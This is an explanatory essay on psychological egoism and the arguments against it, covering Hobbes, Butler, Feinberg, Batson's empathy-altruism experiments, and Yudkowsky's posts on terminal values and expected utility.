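# Psychological egoism and its rebuttal in modeling human values for AI

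## What psychological egoism claims, and when it is true only by definition

Psychological egoism is the thesis that every human motive is ultimately a desire for one's own good. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, the philosopher Joshua May gives the example of Pam, who runs into a burning office building and pulls Jim out. Most people would say that she wanted to save him. An egoist would agree, but would add that she wanted to save him for her own benefit, perhaps to enjoy feeling like a hero or to avoid reproach for standing by. Pam may not be aware of this motive. Few major philosophers have openly defended the thesis. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, it was arguably the dominant view of motivation in the social sciences for much of the twentieth century.

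### Ultimate and instrumental desires

Both sides accept that people help one another, and that they often want to. They disagree about which desires are *ultimate*, meaning that the person wants something for its own sake. A desire is *instrumental* if the person wants something because they believe it will lead to something else they want.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses coffee to illustrate the difference between instrumental and ultimate desires. Someone wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is a bar on Main Street. Together, the desire and the belief cause a desire to go to Main Street. That desire and a further belief, such as that the bus goes there, cause a desire to catch the bus, and so on down to some simple movement of the body. The desire to catch the bus is instrumental, and would normally vanish if the person learned that the bar had closed.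 The desire for espresso may be instrumental too, if the person wants it to stay awake. But the chain must start with an ultimate desire, because otherwise it would run in a circle or go back forever.

Psychological egoism is the claim that *all* of a person's ultimate desires are for that person's own good. Its rival, psychological altruism, is the claim that *some* ultimate desires are for the good of someone else. A single ultimate desire for another person's good, in a single human being, would therefore refute egoism. In *Psychological Egoism*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1978) defines the thesis more strongly, as the claim that people are not *capable* of ultimately wanting anything but their own self-interest. On this definition, universal self-interest follows from psychological law and is not a coincidence.

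Tilley (2022), in *Does Psychological Egoism Entail Ethical Egoism?*, objects to the common formula that people act only when they believe an act to be in their *best* interest, because it attributes more to the egoist than the theory requires. People often take tempting things without asking whether something else would serve them better, and an egoist can accept this. Whether a desire is egoistic also depends on how the person sees the situation. May borrows the case of John, who sees a man with his hair on fire and wants to help him, without realizing that he is looking into a mirror. If the desire is ultimate, it counts as a desire for someone else's good, even though the burning hair is John's own.

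### What the thesis is not

Psychological egoism is the view that people do pursue their own good, while ethical egoism is the view that they *ought* to. Someone could accept psychological egoism and still deplore the behavior it describes.

Psychological hedonism is the narrower thesis that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. It is a form of egoism, but an egoist may hold that people also ultimately desire their own health, power or survival.

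Pursuing one's own good differs from being selfish in the everyday sense. A person who takes a well-earned nap that inconveniences nobody is pursuing his or her own good, but nobody would call the nap selfish. Feinberg and many other writers use "selfish" when stating the egoist's thesis, which makes it sound more cynical than it has to be.

Biologists use "altruism" for behavior that lowers an organism's own fitness (roughly, how many descendants it will have) while raising the fitness of others. An organism with no mind can be an altruist in this sense. A mother who ultimately wants her child to thrive is a psychological altruist, but biologists usually wouldn't call her care altruism, because it tends to increase her own fitness.

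Some desires also aim at neither one's own good nor another's. Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop whose *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) contain the classic attack on egoism, gave malice as an example. Someone bent on revenge wants another person to suffer, and this need not be a desire for their own good, since people ruin themselves for revenge. Feinberg suspects that people have sacrificed themselves to injure others as often as to save them, and reports that Butler regretted that people are not more selfish. The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is that a chimpanzees' tea party take place in the cathedral. The madman doesn't want to enjoy the sight, and might even arrange in his will for the party to happen after his death.

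If anyone has ultimate desires like these, egoism is false. Altruism could still be false too, because neither the avenger nor the madman cares about anyone else's welfare. An ultimate desire to do one's duty, to obey God or to see great works of art preserved would also refute egoism without showing that anyone ultimately cares about the welfare of others.

### Hobbes and Bentham

Philosophers often quote a statement of egoism from chapter 15 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). "No man giveth but with intention of good to himself," Hobbes writes, because giving is voluntary, and in voluntary acts "the object is to every man his own good." He concludes that people should be grateful for gifts, because if givers expect to be disappointed, nobody will begin to trust or help anyone, and people will stay in a condition of war. In chapter 14, he says a giver may hope for friendship or service, a reputation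 for charity, reward in heaven, or relief from "the pain of compassion," which treats even pity as a discomfort that the giver wants to end.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, opened his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) by writing that mankind is governed by "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure." He claimed that they both show people what they ought to do, which is a theory of morality, and determine what they will do, which is a theory of motivation called psychological hedonism. May observes that Hobbes and Bentham mostly assume psychological hedonism and offer little argument for it.

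Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes held the universal thesis, and his own words support both answers. Slomp presents both sides in *On Benevolence and Love of Others*. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes includes the "desire of good to another" among the human passions and calls it benevolence. Elsewhere he explains charity as a person's delight in having enough power to help others as well as himself. Butler took that explanation as a denial that disinterested goodwill exists, and his reading shaped scholarship for two centuries.

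In 1967 the philosopher Bernard Gert challenged the view, which he described as almost unanimous, that Hobbes was a psychological egoist. Gert distinguished psychological egoism, the claim that people never act to benefit others, from what he named *tautological egoism*, the claim that people always act on their own desires, whatever those desires are for. He attributed only tautological egoism to Hobbes. Gregory Kavka, in a 1986 book on Hobbesian theory, likewise treated tautological egoism as a truism. In *Hobbes* (2010), Gert argued that the egoist reading contradicts both Hobbes's account of human nature and his moral and political theory. Slomp reports that most scholars now reject Butler's egoist reading and hold that Hobbes thought disinterested benevolence real but uncommon.

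Part of this disagreement is about what "egoist" means. An egoist as defined above can benefit others as a means to his own good, so Hobbes could count as an egoist under this definition but not under Gert's. The mention of benevolence in chapter 6 doesn't settle much either, since Hobbes doesn't say there whether the desire is ultimate. The Hobbes scholar S. A. Lloyd gives better evidence against reading Hobbes as an egoist, pointing out that he recognized moral and religious interests strong enough to override the fear of death. Those interests are hard to see as means to the agent's own good, at least in people who don't expect a reward in heaven. Still, the sentence about gifts is universal as written, and it is reasonable to read it as egoism.

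Kavka also described a weaker position, "predominant egoism," which holds that people do act unselfishly, but rarely, and typically when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when family, friends or a favorite cause will benefit. This is a plausible picture of human beings, but it contradicts psychological egoism's claim that all human actions are ultimately self-interested.

### The argument from ownership

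Many people reach egoism by a short route that requires no observation of anyone. Feinberg sets out the reasoning, which in steps goes like this:

1. Whenever I act voluntarily, I act on desires that are mine and nobody else's.
2. So whenever I act, I am trying to satisfy my own desires.
3. So whenever I act, I am seeking my own satisfaction, which is something for myself.
4. Anyone who always seeks something for himself is always selfish.

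The argument opens with the premise that every voluntary action comes from "a motive of the agent's own." Feinberg calls this a tautology, a statement true in virtue of its meaning, and no tautology can establish a fact about what people are like. To prove psychological egoism, the egoist would have to show that all these motives are selfish. Whether a motive is selfish depends on what it aims at, and the argument includes no claim about aims. Feinberg adds that, by the argument's standard, an unselfish action would have to have no motive at all.

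The slip happens between steps 2 and 3, on the word "satisfy." A desire is satisfied, in one sense, when the desired thing comes about. The madman's desire is satisfied in that sense if the chimpanzees sit down to tea, although he is dead and feels nothing. Satisfaction in the other sense is a feeling of contentment, and people can get exactly what they wanted without it. Step 2 is true in the first sense only, and step 3 needs the second. (Contentment often does follow success, but whether people act *for* it is a separate question, and partly an experimental one.)

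LaFollette (1988) shows in *The Truth in Psychological Egoism* that the distinction affects how people behave. Two people might each help a friend and feel good afterward. One helped in order to get the good feeling, and would skip helping if she could get it some other way. The other would not, because her friend would then go without help. Both act on their own desires, so the ownership argument cannot be used to distinguish them.

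The standard test case is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002), the egoist first suggests that the soldier is lying or deceiving himself, and that he chose death because he believed he could not live with the guilt of having held back. That could be true of some soldiers, but there is no reason to think it is true of all of them. Such guilt may also depend on a desire to do right that isn't about oneself.

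The egoist then replies that the soldier did what he most wanted to do, so he must have been pursuing his own interest. This is true only by definition, because the egoist now counts satisfying any preference as self-interest. A second soldier who shoves a comrade onto the grenade to save himself also does what he most wants, so by this definition the two men are equally selfish. We can then no longer use the word to distinguish sacrificing oneself from sacrificing someone else, which is the difference that made people care about the question.

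### Could anything count against it?

Feinberg objected to this pattern of retreat in general. He argued that until egoists say what they would count as unselfish behavior, nobody can know what they mean by calling all behavior selfish. If they would count nothing as unselfish, they have put their theory in a "privileged position" where no evidence could refute it, and it can be true only because they have redefined "selfish."

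Hauptli (2013), in *Hauptli's Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"*, a set of notes for philosophy students, summarizes how the redefinition works. "Selfish" ordinarily gets its meaning from the contrast with "unselfish." Without that contrast, "selfish" just means "motivated," and the thesis becomes the claim that all motivated acts are motivated. Anyone who adopted the new usage would soon have to distinguish selfish acts done out of regard for others from selfish acts done out of regard for oneself, and the original question of whether all acts are of the second kind would remain.

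Hauptli rightly doubts that the point about contrasts is as strong as it looks. He cites the philosopher J. L. Mackie's remark that everything in the world could be red. We would have no word for red because we would never notice it, but everything would still be red. Likewise, every ultimate desire could be self-interested even if nobody had ever met an exception. The only part of Feinberg's charge that still holds is the demand that egoists describe an exception in advance.

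In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, May thinks egoists can answer the charge that their theory is unfalsifiable, and he gives three replies. First, falsifiability is a contested test of a scientific theory, and a theory that fails it is not necessarily false. Second, any difficulty in detecting ultimate motives is also a problem for defenders of altruism, who have to detect them too. Third, and most importantly, the careful version of egoism would be refuted by a single ultimate desire that is not for the agent's own good, though such a desire may be hard to detect.

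Feinberg and May disagree less than they seem to. Feinberg rightly criticizes egoists who propose a new hidden motive for each new case, and May describes an egoist who has stopped doing this. Feinberg also allowed that the argument from self-deception (people often hide selfish motives from themselves, so perhaps they always do) contains no logical mistake. But the argument falls far short of showing that they always do, and he left the remaining question to experimental psychologists.

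### Where a desire comes from and what it is for

A more scientific-sounding argument for egoism is based on where our desires come from. Natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and parents train children with rewards and punishments, so on this argument self-interest underlies everything we want.

This confuses the cause of a desire with its object. The desire for water may exist only because thirsty ancestors left more descendants, but a thirsty person wants water and may never have thought about descendants. May borrows William James's example of a steamship, which burns coal all the way across the ocean even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. The same distinction applies to desires learned through reward. Infants might begin with desires only for themselves, learn that pleasing others brings rewards, and in time come to want others' happiness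 for its own sake. An egoist who gives this account has conceded that egoism is false, because the account ends with an ultimate desire for someone else's good.

To avoid the concession, the egoist has to say that concern for others never becomes independent of its rewards and dies out when they stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism reports that evidence for such dependence has not been forthcoming. Even that evidence would not be enough to show that the concern is instrumental. A desire is instrumental when it rests on a *belief* that satisfying it will lead to something else, and rewards might sustain a desire without the person having any such belief.

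Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz argued in 2019 that the origin of a desire still matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on altruism, they classify desires by both what the desire is for and the mechanism that produced it. A desire for another's well-being is "classical" altruism if it arose by accident or from a mechanism that evolved because it helped other organisms. It is "non-classical" altruism if it came from a mechanism that evolved only because it raised its bearer's own fitness. Their main example of such a mechanism is learning from reward, which is so ancient that sea slugs have it. An ultimate desire to help that someone acquired through reward is therefore non-classical altruism.

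The proposal makes precise the egoist's suspicion about where desires come from. Under it, a desire that grew out of reward carries a "taint" but still counts as altruistic, so the taint does not support egoism. One weakness of the proposal is that Piccinini and Schulz count even some instrumental desires for another's good as non-classical altruism, though egoists have never denied that people have such desires. Pam's wish to save Jim would qualify even though she wanted only to feel like a hero.

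## Whether people help others for the sake of their own satisfaction

The argument from ownership fails because we can't tell what a desire is for from whose desire it is. A better argument for egoism is that helping people usually feels good and refusing to help often feels bad. People know this, so perhaps they help to get the good feeling or avoid the bad one. This is an empirical claim, and it could turn out to be true.

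Feinberg tests this idea on a possibly apocryphal story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was arguing in a coach that selfishness prompts every good deed when he saw a sow making a terrible noise because her piglets were drowning in a slough. He stopped the coach, ran back and lifted them onto the bank. His companion asked where the selfishness came in. Lincoln answered that the rescue was "the very essence of selfishness," since he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had driven on.

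Feinberg replies that saving the pigs could not have given Lincoln peace of mind if he had cared nothing for them, so his peace depended on a concern he already had. This argument works well against the idea that Lincoln wanted a glow of satisfaction, but less well against the idea that he wanted relief, which was his own explanation. The sight of the pigs suffering might have been painful even if he did not care about them, just as a pebble in a shoe hurts someone who has no feelings about pebbles.

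### Butler's stone

Feinberg's reply descends from Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons*. In the eleventh sermon, Butler distinguished self-love, which is a person's general desire for his own happiness, from "particular" passions such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love of one's neighbor. Each of these is a desire for some external thing. His argument that they are not self-love in disguise goes like this:

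1. People get pleasure from some things and not from others. They enjoy eating food, and they don't enjoy swallowing a stone.
2. The reason is that they have an appetite for food and none for stones. Without the appetite there would be no pleasure.
3. So the appetite comes before the pleasure, and it is an appetite for the food itself.
4. So people desire things other than their own pleasure.

Butler argued that a person with self-love and no other desires could never be happy, because happiness consists in getting things one wants. He also treated benevolence as a passion like any other. A man who wants the public good and a man who wants honor will both enjoy succeeding, and Butler saw no reason to call either more self-interested.

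Butler also attacked Hobbes's egoistic explanation of charity as delight in one's own power. In a note to the first of the *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, he pointed out that people often wish someone a good that they know they can't provide, and are glad when a third person provides it. People also prefer to help one person over another when helping either would show just as much power. And if goodwill were only delight in power, cruelty would be the same state of mind as kindness, since hurting people exercises power too.

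These are good objections to Hobbes's explanation, and they hold even if some love of power always accompanies benevolence, as Butler was willing to suppose. But they apply only to explanations based on power, so an egoist could accept them all and still say that people help because they enjoy seeing others happy.

### Two senses of pleasure

Feinberg used William James's analogy of a steamship to rebut the argument that people help others only for the good feeling it gives them. A steamship burns coal on every voyage, but burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. Similarly, pleasure could accompany every success in helping someone without being its purpose.

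Feinberg then asks what the hedonist means by "pleasure." The word can mean a pleasant *sensation*, such as a sweet taste, a hot bath or the scent of flowers, or it can mean *satisfaction*, the feeling of gratification at getting what one wanted, whatever that was. A masochist, for example, gets satisfaction from sensations that hurt.

If the hedonist uses "pleasure" to mean pleasant sensations, the thesis is an empirical claim, and it is false. A gourmet may eat only for the flavor, but most hungry people simply want to eat. Feinberg's extreme example is the Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who set themselves on fire and threw themselves on German tanks. They were clearly not seeking pleasant sensations.

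Feinberg argues that if the hedonist uses "pleasure" to mean satisfaction, the thesis can't be stated properly. Suppose people desire only satisfaction. Satisfaction comes from fulfilling a desire, and the only desire they have to fulfill is the desire for satisfaction. If we ask what would fulfill that desire, the answer is satisfaction again, so we never reach anything a person could actually get.

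The distinction also exposes a weakness in Butler's second premise. Satisfaction requires a prior desire, but pleasant sensations don't. The scent of flowers can please a passerby who wanted nothing. Food is an awkward example because eating gives both kinds of pleasure.

### Why Butler's argument does not refute egoism

The early twentieth-century philosopher C. D. Broad thought that Butler had "killed the theory." The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson disagreed in a 1998 book, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their objection with two causal chains. Butler's argument establishes at most this one:

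desire for food → eating → pleasure

The egoist believes in a longer one:

ultimate desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Butler's argument about food and stones is compatible with the longer chain. He showed that people desire food, but not that they desire it for its own sake. To rule out the longer chain, he would need the premise that pleasure requires an *ultimate* desire for the thing that gives it, which no egoist would accept. Feinberg's regress has the same gap. It refutes only the view that people desire nothing besides satisfaction, not even as a means to it, but egoists allow any number of instrumental desires.

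So Butler refuted an argument for egoism, but not egoism itself. Egoists still have to explain where the good feeling from helping comes from. If Lincoln wanted the pigs safe only as a means to feeling better, his good feeling must have come from something other than getting what he ultimately wanted. An egoist can attribute the pleasure of eating to taste and the end of hunger pangs. For helping, the most natural candidate is relief from the distress of watching someone suffer.

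Sober and Wilson based their own argument against hedonism on parental care. A hedonistic parent looks after a child only while believing that this will bring more pleasure than the alternatives, and may stop if that belief fails. A parent who ultimately wants the child to do well needs no such belief. Sober and Wilson concluded that natural selection would probably have favored the second kind of parent, whose care is more reliable. Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder, among others, dispute this. One possible reply is that evolution could have made the belief innate and very hard to shake, in which case the hedonistic parent would be about as reliable.

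Brain research has also given psychological hedonism little support. In 1990 the philosopher Carolyn Morillo argued, mainly from work on rats, that the brain's reward center is also its pleasure center, so pleasure drives action, though she admitted that this was "highly speculative." By manipulating rats' brains, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues later found that an animal's motivation to get something can vary independently of how much the animal enjoys it.

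### How an experiment can separate means from ends

Butler thought that observation had to settle whether people have goodwill toward one another, which he called "a mere question of fact or natural history." He proposed comparing many actions of the same kind done in different circumstances. This would prove which motives the actions don't come from and show with high probability which ones they do.

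Modern experiments use much the same reasoning. LaFollette's first helper would skip helping if she could get the good feeling some other way. Likewise, if people help only to end their own distress, they should help less when they can end it more easily by walking away.

The social psychologist Daniel Batson has run experiments of this kind for decades. By "empathy" he means feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness toward someone in need, which he distinguishes from personal distress, such as alarm or upset. Many studies have found that people who feel more empathy help more. Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that empathy produces an ultimate desire for the other person's good.

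In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1981, 44 students each watched another student, "Elaine," receive electric shocks at random intervals while she tried to do a task. They believed they were watching live, but Elaine was an actress on videotape. She was visibly uncomfortable and explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked each observer whether they would take her place.

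As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the researchers varied two things. To make escape easy, they told some students that they could go home if they refused. They told the others that they would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, they showed each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled out, with values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different. Each combination had 11 students, and these are the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

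| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Difficult escape | 64% | 82% |

The low-empathy students behaved as though they wanted to end their own discomfort. Most of them took the shocks when the alternative was to keep watching, but only two of the 11 did so when they could leave. If empathy were just a stronger form of the same discomfort, the high-empathy students should have left too, since leaving would have spared them the sight of Elaine's pain, even though it would not have helped her. Instead, ten of the 11 stayed to help.

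Eleven students per group is very few, and the difference between 82% and 91% is one person. But Batson's team ran six experiments on this question, with two kinds of need and two ways of making escape easy, and they kept finding the same pattern. The one exception was an experiment in which they told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful." There, even students who reported a good deal of empathy tended to leave when they could. The researchers had expected this, reasoning that fear of pain could outweigh a real desire to help. Their reasoning is fair, since altruism requires only that the desire exists, but the result suggests that the desire is not very strong when the person in need is a stranger.

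### Other explanations of the results

Students who left the room might still have thought about Elaine. Lincoln could easily have driven on too, but his point was that he would have kept thinking about the pigs. If high-empathy students expected to keep thinking about Elaine, then helping was their only way to relieve their distress, and an egoist would predict the same results as Batson. Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this explanation by varying how easy people thought it would be to stop thinking about someone in need. Empathy was still associated with helping when people thought this would be comparatively easy. Lincoln may have been right about himself, but a wish to avoid lasting distress doesn't seem to explain why the people in these experiments helped.

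People who help others might do so because they are afraid of looking bad if they refuse. In a 1986 study by Jim Fultz, Batson and others, students read notes from "Janet Arnold," a lonely first-year student hoping to find a friend, and then had an unexpected chance to volunteer to spend time with her. The researchers told some students to read the notes objectively and others to imagine how Janet felt. They also led some to believe that nobody, including Janet, would know if they refused. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than those who had read objectively, whether or not anyone would find out.

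A student who believes in an all-knowing God can't keep a refusal to help secret from God, even if the experiment hides it from everyone else. Perhaps people help because they fear divine punishment, which they expect to be most likely when they ignore someone they feel empathy for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has systematically explored this explanation. An obvious first test would be to compare believers with atheists. Studies of toddlers provide some indirect evidence, since toddlers are unlikely to worry about divine judgment. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-olds will leave a new toy and cross a room to pick up a clothespin that an adult has dropped, even without a reward. But adults may have rewarded them for helping in the past, and these studies control for selfish motives much less carefully than Batson's do.

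A more radical objection is that people who feel empathy stop distinguishing themselves from the person they are helping. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), reported three studies with a total of 427 students. Each student imagined that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative had, for example, just been evicted, and chose how much help to give, from nothing up to a rent-free home. The researchers measured "oneness" by asking students to pick a pair of overlapping circles that represented the relationship and to rate how far they would use the word "we" for it. Empathy predicted willingness to help, but not significantly once the researchers took oneness into account. In the first study, oneness by itself accounted for 30% of the variation in helping, and empathy for less than 0.5%.

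These results are about what students said they would do in imagined situations. The oneness score may also largely measure how close two people are, and there are many reasons to give a sister a bed before a stranger. The bigger problem is that the conclusion requires students to have thought they *were* the person evicted, and nothing in the circles or the word "we" shows that they did. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, because she is the same person as the 70-year-old who will spend the money. Cialdini and colleagues say that the merging is conceptual, and that nobody feels a sharp pain when someone else stubs a toe. If so, a person who wants to help a friend still wants something for somebody else. Batson and others also found methodological problems in the studies, and when they ran two experiments without those problems, empathy clearly increased helping.

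Cialdini and colleagues make a better point about Batson's general strategy, which was to rule out egoistic motives one at a time, often in different situations. If one experiment shows that guilt doesn't explain helping, and another shows that sadness doesn't, sadness could still have motivated people in the first and guilt in the second. Egoists can use this to defend their theory, but they then need a different selfish motive for each experiment, always one that the experimenters happened not to control for.

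People might also help on principle. Someone may ultimately want to be fair, or to follow a rule of their culture, and help Elaine because the rule requires it. Batson calls the moral version of this "principlism," and wrote in 2011 that there was no clear evidence for or against it. Like a desire to do one's duty, such a motive would count against egoism without supporting altruism, because the helper would ultimately care about the rule, not Elaine.

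Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett suggest that some helping comes from habit or inherited reflexes, without an ultimate desire behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a possible refutation of egoism. Such helping would contradict egoism if egoism is a claim about all behavior, but not if it is a claim only about ultimate desires, since no such desire is involved.

Small samples were common in this field, and many well-known findings in psychology have failed to replicate. McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) therefore ran a much larger online study, with 680 people, and preregistered it, committing to their methods and analysis in advance. They found clear support for the link between empathy and helping. Telling people to imagine how someone feels did not clearly increase empathy compared with giving no instructions, while telling them to stay objective reduced it. Earlier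 studies that compared the two instructions, including the one about Janet, may therefore have worked mostly by suppressing empathy in one group. This suggests that empathy is people's normal response to someone in trouble. The finding about instructions doesn't affect the Elaine experiment, which used similarity instead.

The March 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says Batson and his colleagues have made a strong case that many egoistic explanations of helping are false. It does not conclude that altruism exists, because none of their experiments were designed to rule out the possibility that people helped because of principles, social norms or habit. But it suggests that Batson has arguably made more progress in four decades than philosophers made in two thousand years using a priori argument, anecdote and intuition.

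## Yudkowsky's two arguments against universal selfishness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has written about the goals of AI systems since *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). In November 2007, he argued against universal selfishness in two short posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Both are now on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

### The man who preached selfishness

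In *Fake Selfishness*, dated 8 November 2007, Yudkowsky recalls a man who said he was purely selfish and told Yudkowsky to be purely selfish too. Yudkowsky asked why, since a selfish man should want to be surrounded by altruists he can exploit. The man answered that if Yudkowsky became selfish, he would see that productive work was in his own interest, unlike, for example, passing laws that infringed on the man's property.

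Yudkowsky replied that he already opposed such laws. He also thought of himself as an altruist, so he had taken a job that he expected to benefit many people, including this man, over one that paid more. He said the man would probably lose by converting him and could surely find a more profitable use of his time. Yudkowsky then asked whether the man had started out wanting to be selfish and worked out that preaching was the most selfish thing he could do, or had started out wanting converts and then looked for a way they would benefit him. The man admitted that Yudkowsky might be right about the second possibility.

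Yudkowsky reasoned that if someone acts on a principle, their conduct should roughly match it. Selfishness gives no reason to talk altruists out of their altruism, so the man probably wanted to preach for some other reason and used the principle to justify it afterwards. Yudkowsky had noticed the same thing in religious people. Believers whose religion tells them to stone unbelievers, but who would rather be nice, find a religious reason to be nice. According to a summary of the December 2007 post *Fake Utility Functions*, he later extended the argument to people who try to reduce all of morality to a single principle.

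Yudkowsky also suggests some questions for people who call themselves selfish:

- Would you die now to save the Earth, if the alternative was to live in comfort for a year and then die along with everyone else?
- Would you rather stub your toe, or have a nearby stranger horribly tortured for fifty years without your ever knowing?
- Would you steal a thousand dollars from Bill Gates if nobody, including him, could ever find out? (This one is for selfish libertarians only.)

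A purely selfish person should take the extra year, protect the toe and steal the money. The details exclude the obvious selfish reasons for choosing otherwise. Saving humanity would also save the rescuer, so Yudkowsky has the rescuer die immediately. Knowing about the torture might be upsetting, so he stipulates that the person won't know, which rules out the kind of relief Lincoln said he wanted when he rescued the pigs.

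Someone who sincerely chooses the stubbed toe is not purely selfish. But people don't have to act on their answer to a hypothetical question, and they don't want a reputation for preferring the torture, so even a selfish person has a reason to give the kind answer. People may also claim to be more selfish than they are. The philosopher Richard Moran (2025) points out in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons* that vanity can make egoism attractive. People don't want to look naive about their own motives, and those who say that everything they do is selfish can at least avoid being accused of moral posturing.

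The conversation is good evidence that this man did not live by his principle, but it barely counts against psychological egoism. Psychological egoists don't have to claim that people follow a principle of selfishness, or that they are good at pursuing their own interests. The man may have preached because he enjoyed winning arguments. In that case, Yudkowsky was right that the principle did not cause the preaching, but the man was still seeking his own enjoyment.

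The man was also telling people how they *ought* to live, and someone can do that without believing that everyone is already selfish. Ayn Rand, the novelist who called selfishness a virtue, is an example. A post on the Ayn Rand Society's website explains that she accepted ethical egoism but rejected psychological egoism, and quotes a passage from one of her books that calls the "everyone is selfish" argument a crude equivocation. This combination of views is sensible, since there would be little point in urging people to be selfish if they could not be anything else.

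### Utility and expected utility

Yudkowsky challenged the universal thesis a week later, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (15 November 2007). He calls the object of an ultimate desire a *terminal value*. In his example, someone wants to give his sister penicillin to save her life. Her life is the terminal value, and the penicillin has only instrumental value.

It is tempting to define terminal values as things that people want whatever the consequences. But Yudkowsky would not save his sister if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth, and it would be odd to conclude that he wants her to live only as a means to avoiding black holes. He decided that English was too blunt for the job, and described a very simple decision-maker mathematically. It has four elements:

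1. A list of possible outcomes. The sister lives, or she dies.
2. A list of possible actions. He gives her penicillin, or he doesn't.
3. A *utility* for each outcome, which is a number for how much the decision-maker values it. Here it is 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies.
4. The probability of each outcome given each action. She has a 90% chance of living with penicillin and a 30% chance without it.

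To get the *expected utility* of an action, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} P(O \mid A)\,U(O)$$

Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and not giving it has an expected utility of 0.3. The decision-maker chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is giving the sister penicillin.

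In this system, outcomes have utilities and actions have expected utilities. Both are numbers, but they are different kinds of quantity, like wind speed and temperature. Yudkowsky compares utility and expected utility to *types* in programming, which are categories of data such as numbers and text. In a strict programming language, using one type where another belongs causes an error.

The outcomes in the system don't have to be about the decision-maker. The word "utility" can obscure this, because it suggests something useful or pleasant that the decision-maker receives. As David Schmidtz notes in *Reasons for Altruism*, theorists now often use it to mean something like preference satisfaction, and people can have preferences about anything. So every such decision-maker maximizes its own expected utility, but this is only a formal version of Feinberg's tautology that people act on their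 own motives.

### The mother and the truck

Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that people care only about their own states of mind. On this view, a mother who says she cares about her son's welfare really wants to *believe* that he is doing well, because the belief makes her happy. Yudkowsky objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which would not make her happy. The egoist replies that she still valued that choice above the others, because of "the feeling of importance she attached to that decision."

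Yudkowsky calls this reply a type error. Step by step, the mistake is as follows:

1. The egoist starts with a claim about the utilities of outcomes, which is that they depend only on the mother's state of mind.
2. If so, she is indifferent between any two futures in which she feels the same, and is unlikely to give up her life for anyone.
3. Yudkowsky points out that some mothers do give up their lives.
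4. The egoist replies that the mother put the highest value on pushing her son. But pushing is an action, so this value is an expected utility.
5. The action that a decision-maker chooses *always* has the highest expected utility, whatever outcomes she cares about. So the reply is true, but it does nothing to support the claim in step 1.

In an invented example, a truck is about to hit a boy, and his mother has three options. She can push him out of the way, which will kill her but give him a 90% chance of living. She can stand by while he dies, and grieve. Or she can take a pill that will make her believe he is safe, though the truck will kill him.

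Suppose one mother cares only about her own states of mind. She gives a utility of 0 to being dead, 10 to grief and 100 to the happy belief that her son is safe. Another mother cares about what actually happens. She gives 70 to her son living and her dying, 0 to both dying, and 20 to him dying and her living. These are their expected utilities:

| Action | If she cares about her states of mind | If she cares about what happens |
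|---|---|---|
| Push him | 0 | 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 0 = 63 |
| Stand by | 10 | 20 |
| Take the pill | 100 | 20 |

Both mothers maximize expected utility, but one takes the pill and the other pushes her son. The egoist replies that each mother chose the option she valued most. That is equally true of both, so it can't show that the mother who pushed was selfish. She also didn't push for the sake of the expected utility of 63. She never receives that number, which only summarizes how likely pushing is to bring about the outcomes she cares about.

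If people cared *only* about making the choice they valued most, they would have no basis for choosing. Yudkowsky gives an analogy in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). An ordinary calculator works out what 2 + 3 is. A different calculator might instead work out what it will itself display when someone presses those keys. Any number it displays will be correct, so the question gives no basis for displaying 5 rather than another number.

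Some versions of decision theory separate the types less strictly. A philosopher commenting on *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* welcomed the idea of a type error as an objection to theories that assign values to propositions in general, not only to complete states of the world. In those theories, actions and outcomes can have the same type of value, so the egoist's reply would not be a type error in the programmer's sense. The reply would still fail, because the value of pushing would depend on what the mother expects to happen if she pushes.

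### A thought and what it is about

An egoist might argue instead that the mother can't consult the future itself, only her thoughts about it, so she must really care about something in her own head. Yudkowsky accepts that a state of her mind causes her to act, and that she reaches that state by imagining her son alive. But the thought "my son is still alive" is different from a living son, just as the word "snow" is different from snow. The thought is about the boy, and if she acts on it successfully, he stays alive.

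To aim at her own belief, she would have to imagine *herself believing* that he is alive, and value that highly. People can want such things, as the mother who takes the pill does, but the fact that people act on their thoughts doesn't imply that they are aiming at their own beliefs.

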